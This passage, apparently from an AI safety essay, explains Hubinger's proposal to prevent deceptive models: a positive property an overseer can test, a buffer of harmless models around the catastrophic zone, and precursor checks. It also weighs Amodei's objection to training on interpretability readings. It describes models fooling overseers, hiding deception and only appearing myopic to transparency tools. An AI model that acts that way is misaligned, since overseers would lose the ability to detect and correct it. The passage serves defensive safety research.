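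The approach replaces the negative claim that a model contains no deception with a positive claim that auditors can test. Hubinger states two basic requirements for a model M, using three conditions. S(M) means that M is not catastrophic, A(M) means that M has the chosen property, and O(M) means that an overseer judges M to have that property.

1. A(M) → S(M). Any model with the property is safe in this limited sense.
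2. S(M) and O(M) → A(M). If a model is safe and the overseer approves it, it really has the property.

The second requirement is modest because the overseer only has to be right about safe models, which are not trying to fool anyone. For the same reason, the two requirements are not enough to clear a finished model, since a catastrophic model might trick the overseer into approving it even when both are met. The developer could rely on the approval only if they already knew the model was safe.

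Hubinger therefore adds three conditions on training. Training must start with a model outside the danger zone, the set of catastrophic models. No single training step may take a model from the approved region into that zone, so any path there must first pass through a buffer of harmless models that the overseer rejects. Within the buffer, every step must lead away from the danger zone. If these conditions hold, training never produces a catastrophic model, so the overseer never has to judge one.

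He has a good reason for wanting the buffer. An overseer that looked for deception directly might detect a clumsy deceiver during training and then stop detecting it. The developer could conclude that training had fixed the problem, when the model had only become better at hiding it. A precursor check is meant to flag the model while it is still harmless and further training can be trusted to correct it.

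These conditions are hard to meet. Hubinger acknowledges that a small change to a model's weights might cause a large change in the model, which could carry it across the buffer in one step. A wider buffer is safer but excludes more harmless models, some of which may be the most useful. For example, a company that wants an agent to manage a project for several weeks may not want one that ignores later consequences. The checks also have to work throughout training. If each of 1,000 checks had an independent 0.1% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure would be about 63%.

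The proposal also conflicts with Amodei's advice to keep internal readings out of training. In Hubinger's main version, training rewards the model for convincing the overseer that it has the property, and the overseer may rely on transparency tools. Amodei would expect this to destroy the readings' value as an independent check. Hubinger's answer depends on doing this training before the model becomes deceptive, when it isn't trying to mislead the overseer. But training could still favour a model that only looks myopic to the tools, even if the model has no intention to mislead. A developer who trained on the readings would need a separate test, kept out of training, to check for this.
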